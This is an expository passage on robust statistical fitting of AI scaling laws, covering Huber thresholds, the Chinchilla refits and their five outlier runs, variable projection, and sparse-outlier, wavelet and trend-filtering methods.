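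### What robustness costs

If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and there are no outliers, least squares is the most precise method, and every robust method is less precise. Efficiency measures this loss. Least absolute deviations has an efficiency of 64%, so it needs 100 measurements to match the precision of least squares with 64. With equal numbers of measurements, its error bars are 1/√0.64 = 1.25 times as wide.

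The Huber loss gives up much less efficiency if its threshold suits the noise. Yu and colleagues give the standard recommendation of δ = 1.345σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, to reach 95% efficiency. Tukey's loss reaches 95% at c = 4.685σ. The Huber loss's efficiency works out at 99% with δ = 2σ, 90% with δ = σ and 67% with δ = 0.1σ. As δ shrinks towards zero, the Huber fit turns into least absolute deviations and its efficiency approaches 64%.

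Estimators with high breakdown points lose more efficiency. LTS that keeps only half the data has an efficiency of about 8%, so its error bars are about three and a half times as wide as those of least squares. S-estimation, which picks the curve with the smallest robust measure of residual spread, is more efficient, but *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) gives only 28.7% for the version with a 50% breakdown point. These figures describe large samples and are only a rough guide for a chart of a dozen models, but they suggest that a forecaster with so little data shouldn't routinely trim half of it.

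MM-estimation aims for both a high breakdown point and high efficiency. It starts with a fit that has a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate, uses the residuals to estimate σ, and then refines that fit with Tukey's loss. In theory, the final estimate keeps the breakdown point of the first fit, and the analyst can set the efficiency separately. Yu and colleagues recommend c = 3.44σ, which gives an efficiency of 85%, because higher settings are more sensitive to outliers. In the 2014 comparison's small numerical experiments, however, even a nominal efficiency of 87% led to very low breakdown points and estimates close to least squares.

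A simpler combination is to make a robust fit, drop the points that lie far from it, and run least squares on the rest. Yu and colleagues describe a version by Gervini and Yohai that decides how many points to drop by comparing the largest residuals with what Gaussian noise would produce. If the noise is Gaussian and the sample is large, this method drops almost no points and is as efficient as least squares, yet its breakdown point can still be 50%.

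### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be a little above the ordinary noise and well below a gross error, so it should be set relative to σ. A threshold that is far too high makes the fit effectively least squares, while one that is far too low makes it close to least absolute deviations, which uses the data less efficiently. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, finds that most papers that name their fitting loss use a variant of squared, absolute or Huber loss. Reporting only that a fit used Huber loss tells readers little, because the thresholds in use range over several orders of magnitude.

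The most common setting is δ = 0.001 on the log of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used it for the Chinchilla fit, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) gives it as a standard example of a scaling-law objective. A residual of 0.001 in log loss means the predicted loss is off by about 0.1%, or 0.0025 for a model with a loss of 2.5.

Whether that is a sensible size depends on how much training runs vary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) retrained eight translation models of different sizes with four random seeds each, and the final loss had a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.003 on most of their test sets. If language models with a loss of 2.5 vary by the same amount, δ = 0.001 is about 0.8σ and the efficiency is close to 90%. The true residuals are often larger because the formula is never exactly right, and larger residuals move the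 fit towards least absolute deviations.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models*, compared values of the threshold δ by how well the resulting fits predicted. They report that values above 0.001 fitted the low-compute runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly, while values below it made no material difference. If most residuals already exceeded 0.001, the Huber fit would be nearly the same as least absolute deviations, which would explain why lowering δ further had little effect.

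*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and also chose 0.001, because it gave the highest R². Held-out prediction is a better test. Least squares minimizes the squared residuals used to compute R², so it always has the highest R² on the points used for the fit, if R² is computed on the same scale. Choosing the threshold by R² therefore favors curves that are pulled toward outliers. More convincingly, the paper excluded runs on the two smallest datasets because their loss was still falling when training stopped, a reason that doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

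*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a Huber loss to handle the occasional large residual, and notes that the method becomes ordinary least squares when residuals are small. It sets the threshold at 0.05 on log loss, fifty times the usual value, so a run's pull keeps growing until it misses the curve by about 5%. If most runs miss by well under 1%, this setting gives high efficiency and limits only extreme failures. A run that is 3% off, which may be many times the seed noise, still gets the full squared penalty.

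A threshold copied from one kind of measurement to another can have a different effect on the fit. Krajewski and colleagues use δ = 0.001 in fits of benchmark performance, where the noise is much larger than in loss. In one set of their validation results, the average errors on ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, two language benchmarks, were 0.014 and 0.017 in accuracy, more than ten times the threshold. Few residuals are therefore likely to be small enough for the Huber loss to square them, and the fits are probably close to least absolute deviations, which is a reasonable choice for data with vertical outliers.

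In an early example of a varied threshold, Ghorbani and colleagues applied soft-L1 to the loss itself and chose the parameter f_scale, which plays the role of δ, from 25 values between 0.001 and 0.025. They say the top of that range is effectively least squares. Their seed noise σ was 0.003, so the range runs from about σ/3 to 8σ and covers nearly everything from least absolute deviations to no robustness. They also made the data more robust before fitting by taking the median loss over the last 50,000 training steps instead of the final value.

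An automatic rule avoids this freedom, but it has to measure the right quantity. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, set the threshold for their one-variable fits at

δ = 1.4826 × MAD(y), where MAD(y) = median |y_i − median(y)|

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for Gaussian data. But y here is the measured loss, not the residual, so most of its spread comes from the trend that the curve is supposed to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that if the signal dominates the noise, δ is large and the fit reduces to ordinary least squares.

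Signal outweighs noise in almost any scaling study worth publishing. Losses of 3.5, 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.4 give δ = 0.44, nearly 150 times the seed noise that Ghorbani and colleagues measured. In the five-point example, MAD(y) is 10 and δ is 14.8. This is above 12, so with the faulty point at x = 4, the robust fit has exactly the least-squares slope of 4. Barkeshli and colleagues switch to δ = 0.001 for their two-variable fits to match Hoffmann and colleagues, so their paper contains one fit that is hardly robust and another that comes close to minimizing absolute error.

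Using the MAD of the residuals fixes the problem, provided the residuals come from a fit that the outliers haven't distorted. The standard δ = 1.345σ is then about twice the MAD. With few points and many parameters, the MAD tends to be too small because a flexible formula passes close to most of the data. In the five-point example it is zero, since four points fit perfectly. Repeated training runs, where feasible, give a more reliable estimate of σ.

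Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, do use residuals, and they remove points instead of limiting their pull. They fit S-curves of accuracy on maths problems against the compute spent on reinforcement learning. After an initial fit, they compute a modified z-score for each point:

M_i = 0.6745 × (r_i − median(r))/MAD(r)

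The factor 0.6745 is 1/1.4826, so M_i is roughly the number of standard deviations between a residual and the typical residual. The procedure deletes points whose M_i exceeds a cutoff in either direction, refits and repeats. Some fits then use LTS with C-steps, keeping 75% or 85% of the remaining points. The average error on later, held-out parts of the training curves was about 0.86 percentage points, so the procedure seems to work reasonably well on this data.

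The settings differ across the 33 fits, though. The cutoff is 2.5, 3 or 4, and 17 of the fits use trimming. The fitted ceilings, which are the quantity of interest, all lie between 75.9 and 84.0, so a difference of a point or two between training recipes could partly reflect how many data points the analyst removed. A single rule, fixed before looking at the results, would make the ceilings easier to compare.

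Removal in this order can also miss a bad leverage point. If the initial fit in the five-point example is by least squares, the largest modified z-score is 1.35 whether the faulty point is at x = 4 or x = 10, too low for any cutoff in the paper to delete a point. With the faulty point at x = 10, C-steps from the same starting line then discard a clean score. Ding and colleagues face less risk of this than someone fitting a few small models and one giant one, because training curves usually have points at fairly regular intervals. When one model is much larger than the rest, it is safer to start with a fit that has a high breakdown point and judge the residuals from that. The faulty point's residual from the Theil-Sen line is −30 at x = 4 and −90 at x = 10, and the other four points have residuals of zero.

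## What did five odd points do to the Chinchilla scaling law?

The Chinchilla law is the best-documented case of outliers in an AI scaling fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated its five parameters (E, A, B, α and β) with a Huber loss on the residuals of log loss, and other researchers have since refitted much of the same data with and without five strange points. Developers use the law to divide a compute budget C between model size and training data. Minimising the predicted loss subject to C = 6ND gives

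N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, where a = β/(α + β) and b = 1 − a

If a = 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The original paper estimated a in three ways. Approach 1 found the lowest loss any training run reached at each level of compute, and gave 0.50. Approach 2 fitted a parabola to loss against model size at each of nine compute budgets and tracked the minimum across budgets, which gave 0.49. Approach 3 fitted the formula itself and gave 0.46.

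The small differences between these numbers lead to quite different models. DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. For that budget, Approach 1 recommended 67 billion parameters and Approach 3 recommended 40 billion. The team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion.

### Rebuilding the data

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce Approach 3 without the original measurements. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot in a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper, and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01. That is 0.4% of a loss of 2.5, and the Huber threshold is 0.1%, so this error can push a good run past the threshold.

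The five outliers were large models trained with about 10^19 FLOP. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Each had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation is about 20. At 10^19 FLOP, this means at least 2 billion parameters and at most 0.8 billion training tokens.

That gap is too large to be ordinary noise. When the Chinchilla team trained five models with 1.1 billion parameters on different random subsets of the data, the final losses had a mean of 2.488 and a standard deviation of 0.0026, about 0.1% of the mean. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't know why the losses at the five odd points were so high. They left these points out of their main fit but included them in a fit in an appendix.

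### An optimiser that stopped early

The refit to the other 240 runs gave a = 0.513 and an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Approaches 1 and 2. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original Approach 3 fit implied about 70. The Chinchilla team later confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped before it reached the best fit. This explains the difference, rather than the outliers.

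The team used L-BFGS, an optimiser that adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when progress falls below a fixed tolerance. They averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which doesn't change the best fit but divides the apparent progress at each step by the number of runs.

For example, suppose 400 runs each miss the curve by about 1%. With δ = 0.001, each run adds roughly 0.00001 to the Huber loss, so the sum is 0.004 and the average is 0.00001. A step that reduces the loss by 1% lowers the sum by 0.00004 and the average by 0.0000001. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the optimiser continues if it is minimising the sum but stops if it is minimising the average.

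Stopping the fit early also made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, from 100 bootstrap refits. Each refit stopped close to its starting values, so resampling the data hardly changed the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their refits to completion and found a standard error of 0.018, which makes the 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. A valid interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The published interval also excludes 0.456, the value of a that follows from the paper's own unrounded exponents.

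Rounding caused a further error. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 raises the data term B/D^β by 13%. This adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, roughly 15 times the standard deviation across the team's repeated runs.

A robust loss does not protect against these faults, because they were in the calculation rather than the data. They also affected other work. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that had used the old coefficients, including one in which Epoch AI estimated an upper bound on the compute needed for models that could replace human researchers.

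### The fit with and without the five points

The table shows the original fit and the two refits, with standard errors in parentheses. The last row is calculated from α and β.

| | Original fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
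| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| a, as printed | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.032) |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.567 |

Five runs make up 2% of the data, yet including them raises β by 0.086, more than four times its standard error without them. The model-size terms A and α hardly change. B becomes six times as large, but the increase in β compensates for this. The two versions of B/D^β are equal at about 1 billion tokens, close to where the five runs lie, and they separate as D grows.

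The two fits disagree most about large models. At Chinchilla's size and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the data term is 0.075 in the 240-run fit and 0.041 in the 245-run fit. This term is the most that unlimited extra data could reduce the loss. Including five tiny training runs therefore nearly halves the predicted benefit of more data for a model trained with tens of thousands of times as much compute. The 245-run fit offsets its smaller data term with a higher floor E.

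The printed value of a for all 245 runs is 0.512, but the printed exponents, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, give 0.567. The printed value is almost the same as the one for 240 runs, so it could be a copying mistake. With each tenfold increase in compute, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls by about 5% if a is 0.512 and by 27% if a is 0.567.

The appendix also gives an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter with all the runs included, and states that the main findings don't change. But at Gopher's budget, the printed coefficients give about 6 tokens per parameter (123 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion tokens), while the 240-run coefficients give 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. The finding that the original fit was poor still holds with the five runs included. The recommended model size does seem to change, although the two values of a are less than two standard errors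 apart.

The Huber loss couldn't prevent this because the five runs are leverage points. They were trained on relatively few tokens, where the data term makes up most of the reducible loss. In the 240-run fit, the data term is 40% of the predicted loss for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 0.5 billion tokens, and 14% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. A small change in β therefore changes the first prediction much more, so a run like that has more influence on the fitted β, even though the Huber loss limits the effect of large residuals.

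### Variable projection

Part of the trouble with Approach 3 is that five parameters are hard to search at once. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, use the fact that the formula is linear in three of them. Once α and β are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are just two columns of numbers, and ordinary linear regression finds the best E, A and B exactly. Their method, called VPNLS (variable projection with non-negative least squares), works as follows:

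1. Lay out a grid of candidate pairs (α, β), for example 32 values of each, or 1,024 pairs.
2. For each pair, calculate N_i^−α and D_i^−β for every run.
3. Find the E, A and B, none of them negative, that minimise Σ(L_i − E − A N_i^−α − B D_i^−β)².
4. Record that minimum as the pair's score and pick the pair with the lowest score.
5. Refine α and β from there with a local optimiser, solving for E, A and B again at every step.

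A five-parameter grid with the same number of candidates would have only four values of each parameter. The two-parameter search, over α and β, is also far better conditioned. The condition number is the ratio of the fitting criterion's steepest curvature to its shallowest. On noise-free data from a made-up law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, it was about 3.5 × 10^11 for the five-parameter search and about 11 for the two-parameter search.

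Near the best fit, the criterion is shaped like a valley whose length-to-width ratio is the square root of the condition number. This ratio is about 600,000 for the five-parameter fit and about three for the two-parameter fit. In the five-parameter valley, an optimiser quickly descends the steep sides, which correspond mainly to α and β, but the floor is almost flat along A and B, so the optimiser is more likely to stop early even with a sensible tolerance.

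The comparison makes VPNLS look somewhat better than it should, because the 3.5 × 10^11 is for a search over A and B themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues searched over the logarithms of E, A and B, which helps a lot. Czech and colleagues also used each method to fit 9,216 noisy simulated datasets. The largest error in a was 34% for VPNLS, 44% for the Chinchilla version of Approach 3 started from a grid, and 296% for a five-parameter search without the logarithms from a single random starting point. Typical accuracy was about the same for VPNLS and the Chinchilla version, so the main benefits of VPNLS are simplicity and fewer very large errors.

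VPNLS as published minimises squared residuals, so its better conditioning helps it find the minimum more reliably but doesn't stop outliers from moving that minimum to the wrong place. Czech and colleagues removed outliers before most of their fits to real data. On 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP, VPNLS gave β = 0.459, while a different program with a Huber loss gave 0.408. The choice of loss can therefore matter even when the five odd runs are excluded.

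A user of the VPNLS code then put the five runs back and posted the results on GitHub. Nobody has reviewed this test, but its results match the theory's predictions. β rose from 0.459 to 0.680 under squared-error VPNLS and from 0.396 to 0.499 under a standard Huber fit, about half as much. The code has since gained a Huber loss option, and the documentation's example on the Chinchilla data uses it with δ = 0.001. With α and β fixed, a Huber fit of E, A and B still has no false minima, so the method keeps most of its advantages. The user's Huber result suggests that the five runs would still raise β by about 0.1 with this option.

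### Bias without any outliers

Approach 2 can also give a wrong answer when every measurement is perfect. Along a line of constant compute, let w be the natural log of N divided by its optimal value. The loss above the floor is then

X e^(−αw) + Y e^(βw)

where X and Y are the model-size and data terms at the optimum. If α = β, the two sides of this curve mirror each other and the fitted parabola has its minimum in the right place. If α and β differ, one side is steeper, and the parabola's minimum shifts towards the shallower side.

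Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from the Chinchilla formula with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, and applied Approach 2. Every recommended model size was off by the same factor, so the exponents a and b were still exactly right. The size of the error depends on the range of model sizes tested. In an example from Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, a web version of the study, models range from an eighth to eight times the optimal size. At 10^24 FLOP, Approach 2 recommends 3.92 trillion tokens, 3% below the true optimum of 4.04 trillion. The shortfall grows to 23% with a range of 16 times in each direction and one exponent three times the other.

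No robust loss can fix this, because there are no bad points to discount. An outlier test could even reject correct measurements at the ends of the range, where a parabola fits worst. Poorly centred experiments cause more trouble. If the tested sizes are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, only the level of the recommendation is wrong. If the offset changes with compute, the exponents are wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. The published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all look somewhat off-centre.

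Czech and colleagues estimated what this could cost for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They read the loss measurements from a figure in the Llama 3 paper and fitted them with both approaches. The recommended token count was about 60% higher with Approach 2 than with Approach 3. If the Approach 3 surface is right, a better split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss as following Approach 2 with 6.5% less compute. They put the cost of the wasted compute at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

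That price assumes each H100 chip performs nearly 10^15 FLOP per second, about its peak speed for 16-bit training. At half of peak speed, which is more realistic, the waste would cost about $2.8 million.

The parabola's share of the 6.5% waste is harder to determine. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with a similar law and deliberately off-centre experiments, the waste was only 0.2%. In the real data, the waste almost disappeared once they removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum. Most of it therefore seems to come from how the Llama 3 experiments were spread out, so fitting a parabola to other experiments won't necessarily waste 6.5%.

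### Errors in the model sizes

The values on the horizontal axis can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those given by a standard formula for all 50 models listed, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with the formula's counts made no meaningful difference, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

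They then altered the parameter counts, N, to test how robust the fitted law is to errors in them. Multiplying every N by the same constant c changes A to about A·c^α and leaves α alone, so the recommended number of tokens per parameter changes by a constant factor. Random errors in N mostly widen the error bars.

Adding a constant to every N does more damage. This can happen if one study counts the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process, and another leaves them out. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model, which has about 42 million, but makes no visible difference to a model with 16 billion. The small models therefore shift sideways on the plot, which changes the slope. As the added constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Errors that stretch or compress the whole range of sizes also change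 α. Both kinds of error can make the optimal number of tokens per parameter rise or fall with compute when it should be flat.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results withstand sizeable errors. This is fair for errors that affect all models by a similar percentage, but a method that can return any α between 0.20 and 0.48 isn't robust to additive errors. The study also never changes a loss, so it doesn't test how a few badly measured or badly trained runs can affect the fit. In the 245-run refit, five high losses changed β much more than the 15% disagreement over model sizes changed any estimate.

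### Are the five points errors?

Independent accidents are very unlikely to explain the five bad fits. Those five runs are also the five with the fewest tokens per parameter. If accidents had affected five of the 245 runs at random, the chance of their being exactly those five would be about 1 in 7 billion. Something about training a large model on very little data must have raised the losses, perhaps a fault in the training or an effect that the formula doesn't capture.

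Barkeshli and colleagues blame poor optimisation, which is plausible because the runs were so short. If they used batches of 1.5 million tokens, as Chinchilla did at the start of its training, 0.8 billion tokens would allow only about 530 updates. Settings that work for a long run could easily fail in so few updates, and better settings might bring the losses back to the curve.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think that the formula doesn't apply to such runs. In their theory, the power laws hold only for large, well-trained models, so they leave runs with too little data out of the fit. They argue that the data exponent is always 1/3, for reasons that have little to do with the data, and they cite Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 as support. The estimate with the five runs included is 0.45, which is much further from 1/3. Excluding these runs is consistent with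 the theory, but it means that they can't be used to test it.

The Chinchilla formula could also be missing a term. It adds a penalty for a small model to a penalty for little data, and the two never interact, so at a fixed number of tokens a bigger model always has a lower predicted loss. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds a penalty proportional to N^γ/D^δ, which grows when a model is large for its data. The extended law reduces to Chinchilla's if this penalty is negligible and the other two are small. The new penalty would be most likely to show in a run with 0.4 tokens per parameter. However, the paper interprets the penalty as overfitting, which is unlikely when a model sees each piece of text once.

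The Chinchilla formula seems imperfect even without the five runs. Barkeshli and colleagues removed them and then fitted a separate data exponent for each model size. The formula uses a single exponent, β, for all model sizes, but the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two extreme values. For this dataset, they prefer more flexible methods such as kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from similar runs. Kernel regression is less useful for forecasting, because there are no similar runs far beyond the data.

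A direct test would be to train several large models at 0.1 to 0.4 tokens per parameter, with different seeds and learning rates tuned for short runs. If the losses fell to the curve, the original five points would be the result of training errors. If the losses stayed high, the formula would hold only above some ratio higher than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and researchers should report that limit with the fit.

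Until someone does this, leaving out the five points is reasonable for forecasts of frontier models, which train on far more tokens per parameter. The exclusion should be based on tokens per parameter, not loss. Barkeshli and colleagues dropped the five runs with the highest losses, which happen to be the same runs here, but in another dataset that rule could remove correct measurements.

Excluding unusual runs can also remove the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios an analyst needs to tell the effect of model size from the effect of data. If N and D always rise together, many combinations of the two terms fit equally well. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits of the Chinchilla formula to models trained on Wikipedia text gave A = 4.26 million when N and D rose together across runs, and A = 239 when they varied separately. The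 other 240 Chinchilla runs still cover a wide range of ratios, so losing five at the extreme does little harm. But in a study with only a dozen runs, dropping the one with an unusual ratio could make the two terms impossible to separate.

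## Can outliers be separated from a smooth curve as a sparse component?

An analyst who leaves out bad runs by hand, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the Chinchilla data, has to notice them first. Another approach is to use the measurement model y_i = f(x_i) + e_i + o_i and estimate each run's gross error o_i together with the curve f, with a penalty that keeps most of the gross errors at zero.

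### The Huber loss as an outlier model

The simplest penalty charges a price λ for each unit of gross error:

minimise Σ (y_i − f(x_i) − o_i)²/2 + λ Σ |o_i|

over both the curve and the errors. Suppose the curve is fixed for the moment, so each point has a known residual r = y − f(x). The best o for that point minimises (r − o)²/2 + λ|o|, and there are two cases:

- If |r| ≤ λ, any non-zero o adds more to the penalty than it saves, so o = 0 and the cost is r²/2.
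- If r > λ, the derivative −(r − o) + λ is zero at o = r − λ. The cost is λ²/2 + λ(r − λ) = λ(r − λ/2). A large negative residual gives the mirror image.

These are the two branches of the Huber loss with δ = λ. For example, if r = 5 and λ = 1, the best o is 4. The remaining residual of 1 adds 0.5 to the objective and the penalty adds 4, for a total of 4.5. The Huber formula gives the same value, 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5. She and Owen prove that the two fits still match when the analyst estimates the noise level σ at the same time.

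Every Huber fit of a scaling law is therefore also an estimate of sparse errors. With the usual threshold of 0.001 on log loss, any run whose loss differs from the curve by more than about 0.1% gets a non-zero o_i. If the formula's error is usually larger than that, most runs count as outliers and the errors aren't sparse.

This rule for choosing o is called soft thresholding, and it always leaves λ of a large residual behind. In the earlier five-point example, a harness bug cut the score at x = 4 from 50 to 20, so the true error is −30. With λ = 1, the fitted line is 10.5 + 9.5x and the estimated error is −27.5. The remaining residual of −1 still pulls the line down, so the slope is 9.5 instead of 10. The Huber loss only limits the influence of unrepresentative runs, although Song and colleagues describe it as "effectively ignoring" them.

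### Removing the whole error

An analyst can instead limit the number of non-zero errors to k. Setting o_i equal to the whole residual reduces that point's term in the sum of squares to zero, so the sum is smallest when the k non-zero errors go to the points with the largest squared residuals. The fit then minimizes the sum of the n − k smallest squared residuals, which is least trimmed squares with h = n − k.

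A related penalty adds λ²/2 for each non-zero error, however large it is. The objective is then smallest when o = r if |r| > λ and o = 0 otherwise, a rule called hard thresholding. With r = 5 and λ = 1, the estimated error is 5 and the objective is 0.5.

She and Owen show that any such rule corresponds to an M-estimate whose pull is

ψ(r) = r − o(r)

The part of the residual that the thresholding rule doesn't remove still affects the fitted curve. Soft thresholding leaves λ of an outlier's residual, however large the residual is, and hard thresholding leaves none. Hard thresholding comes from a constant penalty on each nonzero outlier term. This penalty is non-convex, so the criterion can have several local minima, but non-convex penalties handle leverage points much better than convex ones.

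She and Owen demonstrate this on a standard artificial dataset of 75 points. The first ten are bad leverage points, each with an error of 10, and the next four are good leverage points. Soft thresholding estimated errors of −7.6 to −9.7 for the four good points and no error for the ten bad ones, and no choice of λ fixed this. Hard thresholding estimated errors of 9.7 to 10.8 for the ten bad points and no error for the other 65.

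The linear penalty helps to explain the failure. It is proportional to the size of each error, so ten errors of 10 add up to 100λ, while the four false errors add up to only about 34λ. The penalty is therefore smaller when the fit bends towards the bad points and treats the good ones as outliers. A fixed penalty per outlier doesn't guarantee the right answer either, since the total is still smaller for four outliers than for ten. The result depends on how well the rest of the data fits and on where the search starts. She and Owen recommend starting from a robust fit, and warn that their method may not recover if that first fit is badly wrong.

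They also ran simulations with 1,000 points and 15 predictors. When 200 of the points were outliers far from the rest, hard thresholding missed 0.4% of them, MM-estimation missed 96%, and least trimmed squares missed all of them. Hard thresholding wrongly flagged slightly more of the good points, 2.1% compared with 1.3% for MM-estimation and 0.5% for least trimmed squares. With only ten outliers, the methods were much closer. Hard thresholding missed 0.8% of them, MM-estimation 3.4%, and least trimmed squares 1.4%.

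The threshold has to suit the number of points, because a larger dataset contains more extreme noise. A classical choice, which She and Owen adjust for leverage, is

λ_i = σ√(2(1 − h_i) log n)

where h_i is the point's leverage. For a point with little leverage, this is 2.2σ with a dozen measurements and 3.7σ with 1,000. The threshold is lower for high-leverage points to allow for their smaller residuals. In their simulations, She and Owen chose λ with a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a better fit against the number of outliers declared. A chart of a dozen models has too few points for that to be reliable.

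### Waves and spikes

So far, f has been a formula with a few parameters. If nobody knows the right formula, an analyst can make the weaker assumption that the curve is smooth, meaning that a few low-frequency waves describe it well. A spike at a single point, however, takes waves of every frequency to build. When the data is written as a sum of waves, the curve is therefore concentrated in a few coefficients, while the spike adds a small amount to every coefficient.

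The discrete cosine transform does this for evenly spaced points. With 16 points, numbered i = 0 to 15, the coefficients are

c_k = √(2/16) Σ y_i cos(πk(2i + 1)/32), for k = 1 to 15

and c_0 is a quarter of the sum of the y_i. The transform is orthonormal, so the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared data.

The curve 5cos(π(2i + 1)/32) falls smoothly from about 5 to about −5, and its only non-zero coefficient is c_1 = 14.1. A spike of height 4 is nearly as tall as the curve's peak, but it adds at most 4 × √(2/16) = 1.4 to any coefficient, about a tenth of c_1.

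An alternating algorithm uses this difference to separate them:

1. Set every o_i to zero.
2. Subtract the current o_i from the data, transform the result, and set every coefficient smaller than 2 to zero.
3. Transform back to get the smooth curve.
4. Subtract that curve from the original data. Each residual larger than 1 becomes the new o_i, and the other o_i are zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the o_i stop changing.

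Suppose the spike is at i = 5. In the first round, step 2 keeps only c_1, which is 14.8 instead of 14.1 because of the spike. The residual at i = 5 is 3.89 and no other residual exceeds 0.24, so step 4 finds only the spike. In the second round, the estimate of the spike is 3.997. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of 36 each round.

She and Owen's method has the same structure, with an ordinary least-squares fit in place of steps 2 and 3. The thresholds of 2 and 1 worked here because we chose them already knowing the answer. On real data, analysts usually start with high thresholds and lower them gradually, so the clearest features appear first.

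Adjacent errors are much harder to separate. Suppose the last four points are each 4 too low. They add about 5.1 to c_1, and give c_0 and c_2 values of −4.0 and −3.6. Those three coefficients account for 86% of the sum of squares of the four errors, and all three pass the threshold, so the algorithm treats most of the error as part of the smooth curve. Training runs produce such errors. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which persist and can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. If one checkpoint is inside a wide spike, the scores from neighbouring checkpoints will often be bad too.

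Uneven spacing is also a problem, because the cosine waves are orthonormal only on an even grid and companies don't release models at regular intervals. An analyst could interpolate the data onto an even grid, but this spreads each error to nearby grid points. With linear interpolation, a grid point halfway between an accurate measurement and one that is 4 too high will be 2 too high, so a single bad measurement can become several adjacent bad values. Fitting the waves to the original points by regression avoids interpolation, but the estimate of each coefficient then depends on which other waves are in the fit.

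Cosines also flatten out at both ends, so they fit a trend that is still rising poorly. A low-degree polynomial is usually better. An analyst who trusts a formula such as Chinchilla's has little reason to transform the data, because the formula's five parameters already restrict the curve more than a general assumption of smoothness would.

### Wavelets and trend filtering

Some curves are smooth except for one abrupt change, and reproducing a sharp corner takes many cosines. Wavelets are short waves of several widths, each covering only part of the range. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, compares the average of one stretch of data with the average of the next. A smooth curve mostly needs wide wavelets, and a corner adds narrow ones only near the corner.

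Wavelets also represent spikes with few coefficients. With 16 points, a spike of height 4 has just five non-zero Haar coefficients (2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0), while its cosine coefficients are all non-zero and none exceeds 1.4. Standard wavelet denoising keeps the large coefficients and drops the small ones, so it may keep a big outlier as if it were signal. A robust version therefore still needs the separate outlier terms o_i.

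Trend filtering finds a curve made of straight segments with as few bends as possible. For evenly spaced points, f_{i−1} − 2f_i + f_{i+1} is the change in slope at point i. With outlier terms included, the method minimises

Σ (y_i − f_i − o_i)²/2 + λ₁ Σ |f_{i−1} − 2f_i + f_{i+1}| + λ₂ Σ |o_i|

This shape suits some AI data. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that early in training, a language model's loss typically falls quickly, then abruptly starts to fall more slowly. On a plot of log loss against log training steps, the curve is close to a series of straight segments, and the pattern holds across model sizes and training setups. Points evenly spaced in steps are not evenly spaced in log steps, so an analyst would have to replace the second differences with changes in slope per unit of log steps.

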